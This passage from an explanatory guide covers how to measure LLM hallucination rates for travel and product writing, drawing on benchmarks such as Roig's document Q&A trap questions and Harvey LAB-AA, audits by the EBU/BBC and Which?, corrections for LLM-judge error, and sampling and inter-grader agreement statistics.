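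A score may also include answers from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June, it noted that 9% of the questions had gone to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. To reproduce a published score, an evaluator therefore needs to know the model's name, the settings and any fallback.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% does not estimate the share of claims that would be false in a travel article. AA-Omniscience has no category for travel or shopping, and its prompt encourages models to abstain, whereas a request for 800 words on Ostlebridge does not. Tests closer to the subject, such as GeoHaluBench for places and ShoppingComp for products, have their own limits. A closed-book score is also weak evidence of how a model performs when it can search, although Jackson and colleagues argue that background knowledge helps a model search well. They suggest that a model with low accuracy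 and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools because it is better at recognising what it needs to look up.

### Tests that supply the documents

Evaluators can also test how often a model invents details that are missing from the documents it receives, such as a specification sheet. Roig (2026) measured this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, using software that filled a database with invented facts and then used templates to turn them into documents. Because the database already contained every right answer, a program could do the grading without human graders or an LLM judge.

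Some of the questions were traps that asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which a model made up an answer. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four temperature settings. The experiments used 172 billion tokens, nearly all in documents the models had to read.

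| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B |

The median model made up answers to about a quarter of the trap questions even at the shortest length. The lowest rate at 200,000 tokens might have been lower if GLM 4.5 had been among the 11 models tested at that length. But length clearly matters for some models, such as GLM 4.6, whose rate rose from 7% at the shortest length to 70% at the longest.

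The denominator again makes a large difference. If one in 20 of a publisher's questions concerned something missing from the documents, a model that invented answers to 25% of those questions would do so for only 1.25% of all questions. Roig also reports each model's rate at the temperature where it was lowest, which makes the models look slightly better. Setting the temperature to zero was not a reliable fix, since a higher setting led to less fabrication in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

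In Roig's test, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents correctly but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions. An evaluator should therefore include questions that the documents can't answer, such as whether the Tolwick K20 has a filter when its specification sheet mentions none. The documents should also be about as long as the ones writers use. Roig did not test the leading commercial models, so the results are more useful for designing such a test than for choosing among those models.

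A more recent test, Harvey LAB-AA, checks whole documents for hallucinations. Models write legal memos and similar papers from case files, and one LLM judge lists statements that the files contradict or don't support. A second judge re-examines each item and can dismiss it. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis chose this rule after legal experts named hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one thorough response over another.

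A publisher could apply the same rule to product descriptions, since one false guarantee can make a page unusable. The resulting error rate will be much higher than a rate per claim. Most AI-generated itineraries, for example, could contain a mistake even if few of their claims were wrong.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An LLM judge can check thousands of claims cheaply, but its errors badly distort the measured hallucination rate when the true rate is low. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims and 200 of them (2%) are false. If the judge catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 3% of the true ones, it flags 180 false claims and 294 true ones, for a measured rate of 4.7%.

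False claims flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180

True claims flagged: 9,800 × 0.03 = 294

Reported rate: (180 + 294) / 10,000 = 4.74%

The reported rate is more than twice the real one, and 62% of the flags are mistaken. Improvements are also hard to see. If a better model halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to 3.87%, and even a model that made no errors would have a reported rate of 3%.

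An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. If s is the share of false claims that the judge catches and f is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In this case, the formula gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%. The correction depends heavily on f. If an evaluator assumed that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of true claims, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. To estimate s and f, people have to check a random sample of the claims the judge accepted and some of those it flagged.

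Judges also struggle with answers that fall between categories. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade the same responses ten times, then examined the ones whose grades varied most. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The answer in the key was 200, and a model answered 180. Another was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in a department. The model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number, but the answer in the key was seven.

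The second reply could count as an abstention because it gives no figure. But it also makes a confident claim about the series, which is false if the key is right. Evaluators need a rule for such replies before grading starts. They also need one for approximate numbers, since an article might reasonably describe a 1.7-litre kettle as holding "about 1.5 litres", but a product page should not.

Changing the judge can shift a model's score even if the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis updated the judge for some of its tests in August 2026, most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, but one gained 2.7 points. A comparison over time should therefore use one judge throughout, or regrade the old answers with the new judge.

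### Audits of finished assistants

People mostly use assistants that combine a model with search and the company's instructions. In two 2025 audits, people judged answers from such products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran the larger one, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem.

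The journalists judged sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact as well as accuracy, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate, though it is often taken for one. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, which is an upper limit on major hallucinations because it includes outdated information as well as invented details. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since assistants use their journalism and compete with it for readers.

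The consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and travel. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The scores combined accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so Perplexity's score does not mean that 29% of its answers were false. One question gave the annual allowance for ISAs, British tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the error.

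With only 40 questions, small differences between the tools' scores may be due to chance. If each answer had been graded simply as pass or fail, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 70% would be about 14 points either way.

In reply to Which?, Google and Microsoft pointed out that they tell users to check answers, and OpenAI said that its latest model was its most accurate yet. Telling users to check doesn't make the answers more accurate, but OpenAI's reply is a stronger objection because a company may replace a model before an audit of it appears. A company could also fairly object if an audit tested a free version, or left search off, and then drew conclusions about the paid product. Auditors can meet these objections by recording the version, date and settings, keeping every answer, and repeating the audit after an update.

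### Measuring errors in one's own texts

A publisher can get a more useful figure than any of these by testing its own copy. It can sample unedited drafts to measure how often the model is wrong, or published pages to measure how many errors reach readers. The sample should be random, because articles that people have complained about will give a much higher rate.

The evaluator then splits each text into atomic claims and picks some at random. To estimate a rate of about p to within e either way, the number of independent claims needed is

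n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a rate of around 5%, give or take two percentage points, this comes to 456 claims. Claims from the same article are not independent, however, because errors cluster. If m is the number of claims taken from each article and ρ is the correlation between them, the evaluator should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.1. An evaluator who checks ten claims from each article needs 867 claims from 87 articles, but one who checks four from each needs only 593 claims from 149 articles. Spreading the sample over more articles therefore reduces the number of lookups.

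A small sample with no errors is weak evidence of accuracy. If none of n independent claims is false, the model's actual error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 claims.

Two graders should check every claim separately against outside sources, without knowing which model wrote it. They mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and note whether a contradicted claim was hedged, outdated or copied from a source. A third person can settle disagreements. Contradicted claims that were not hedged, outdated or copied are hallucinations.

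The evaluator should report Cohen's kappa as well as the simple rate of agreement, which looks high whenever errors are rare. Suppose each grader marks 25 of 500 claims as false, but they agree on only 15 of these. They still agree on 480 of the 500 claims, or 96%. If they had marked claims at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 90.5%, so kappa is

(0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

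This is a warning that the grading rules need work, for instance on how close a distance must be to count as right.

The published result should let a reader recalculate the rate with another denominator. A report on places might read as follows.

> An invented example reads, "Two graders checked 600 claims about places, four from each of 150 unedited articles that Model B wrote in May 2026 with search on. They found 30 hallucinations, or 5.0% of claims (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0%, allowing for clustering). Six more claims were outdated. The graders found no evidence for or against 42 others."

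If all 42 unsettled claims turned out to be hallucinations, the rate would be 12%. The report should give that figure too.

The error rate for claims about products needs to be measured separately from the rate for places, using its own sample. Suppose 8% of place claims and 2% of product claims are false. A publisher with equal numbers of each would have an overall error rate of 5%. If product claims grew to four fifths of the total, the overall rate would fall to 3.2%, even though the model was no more accurate about either.
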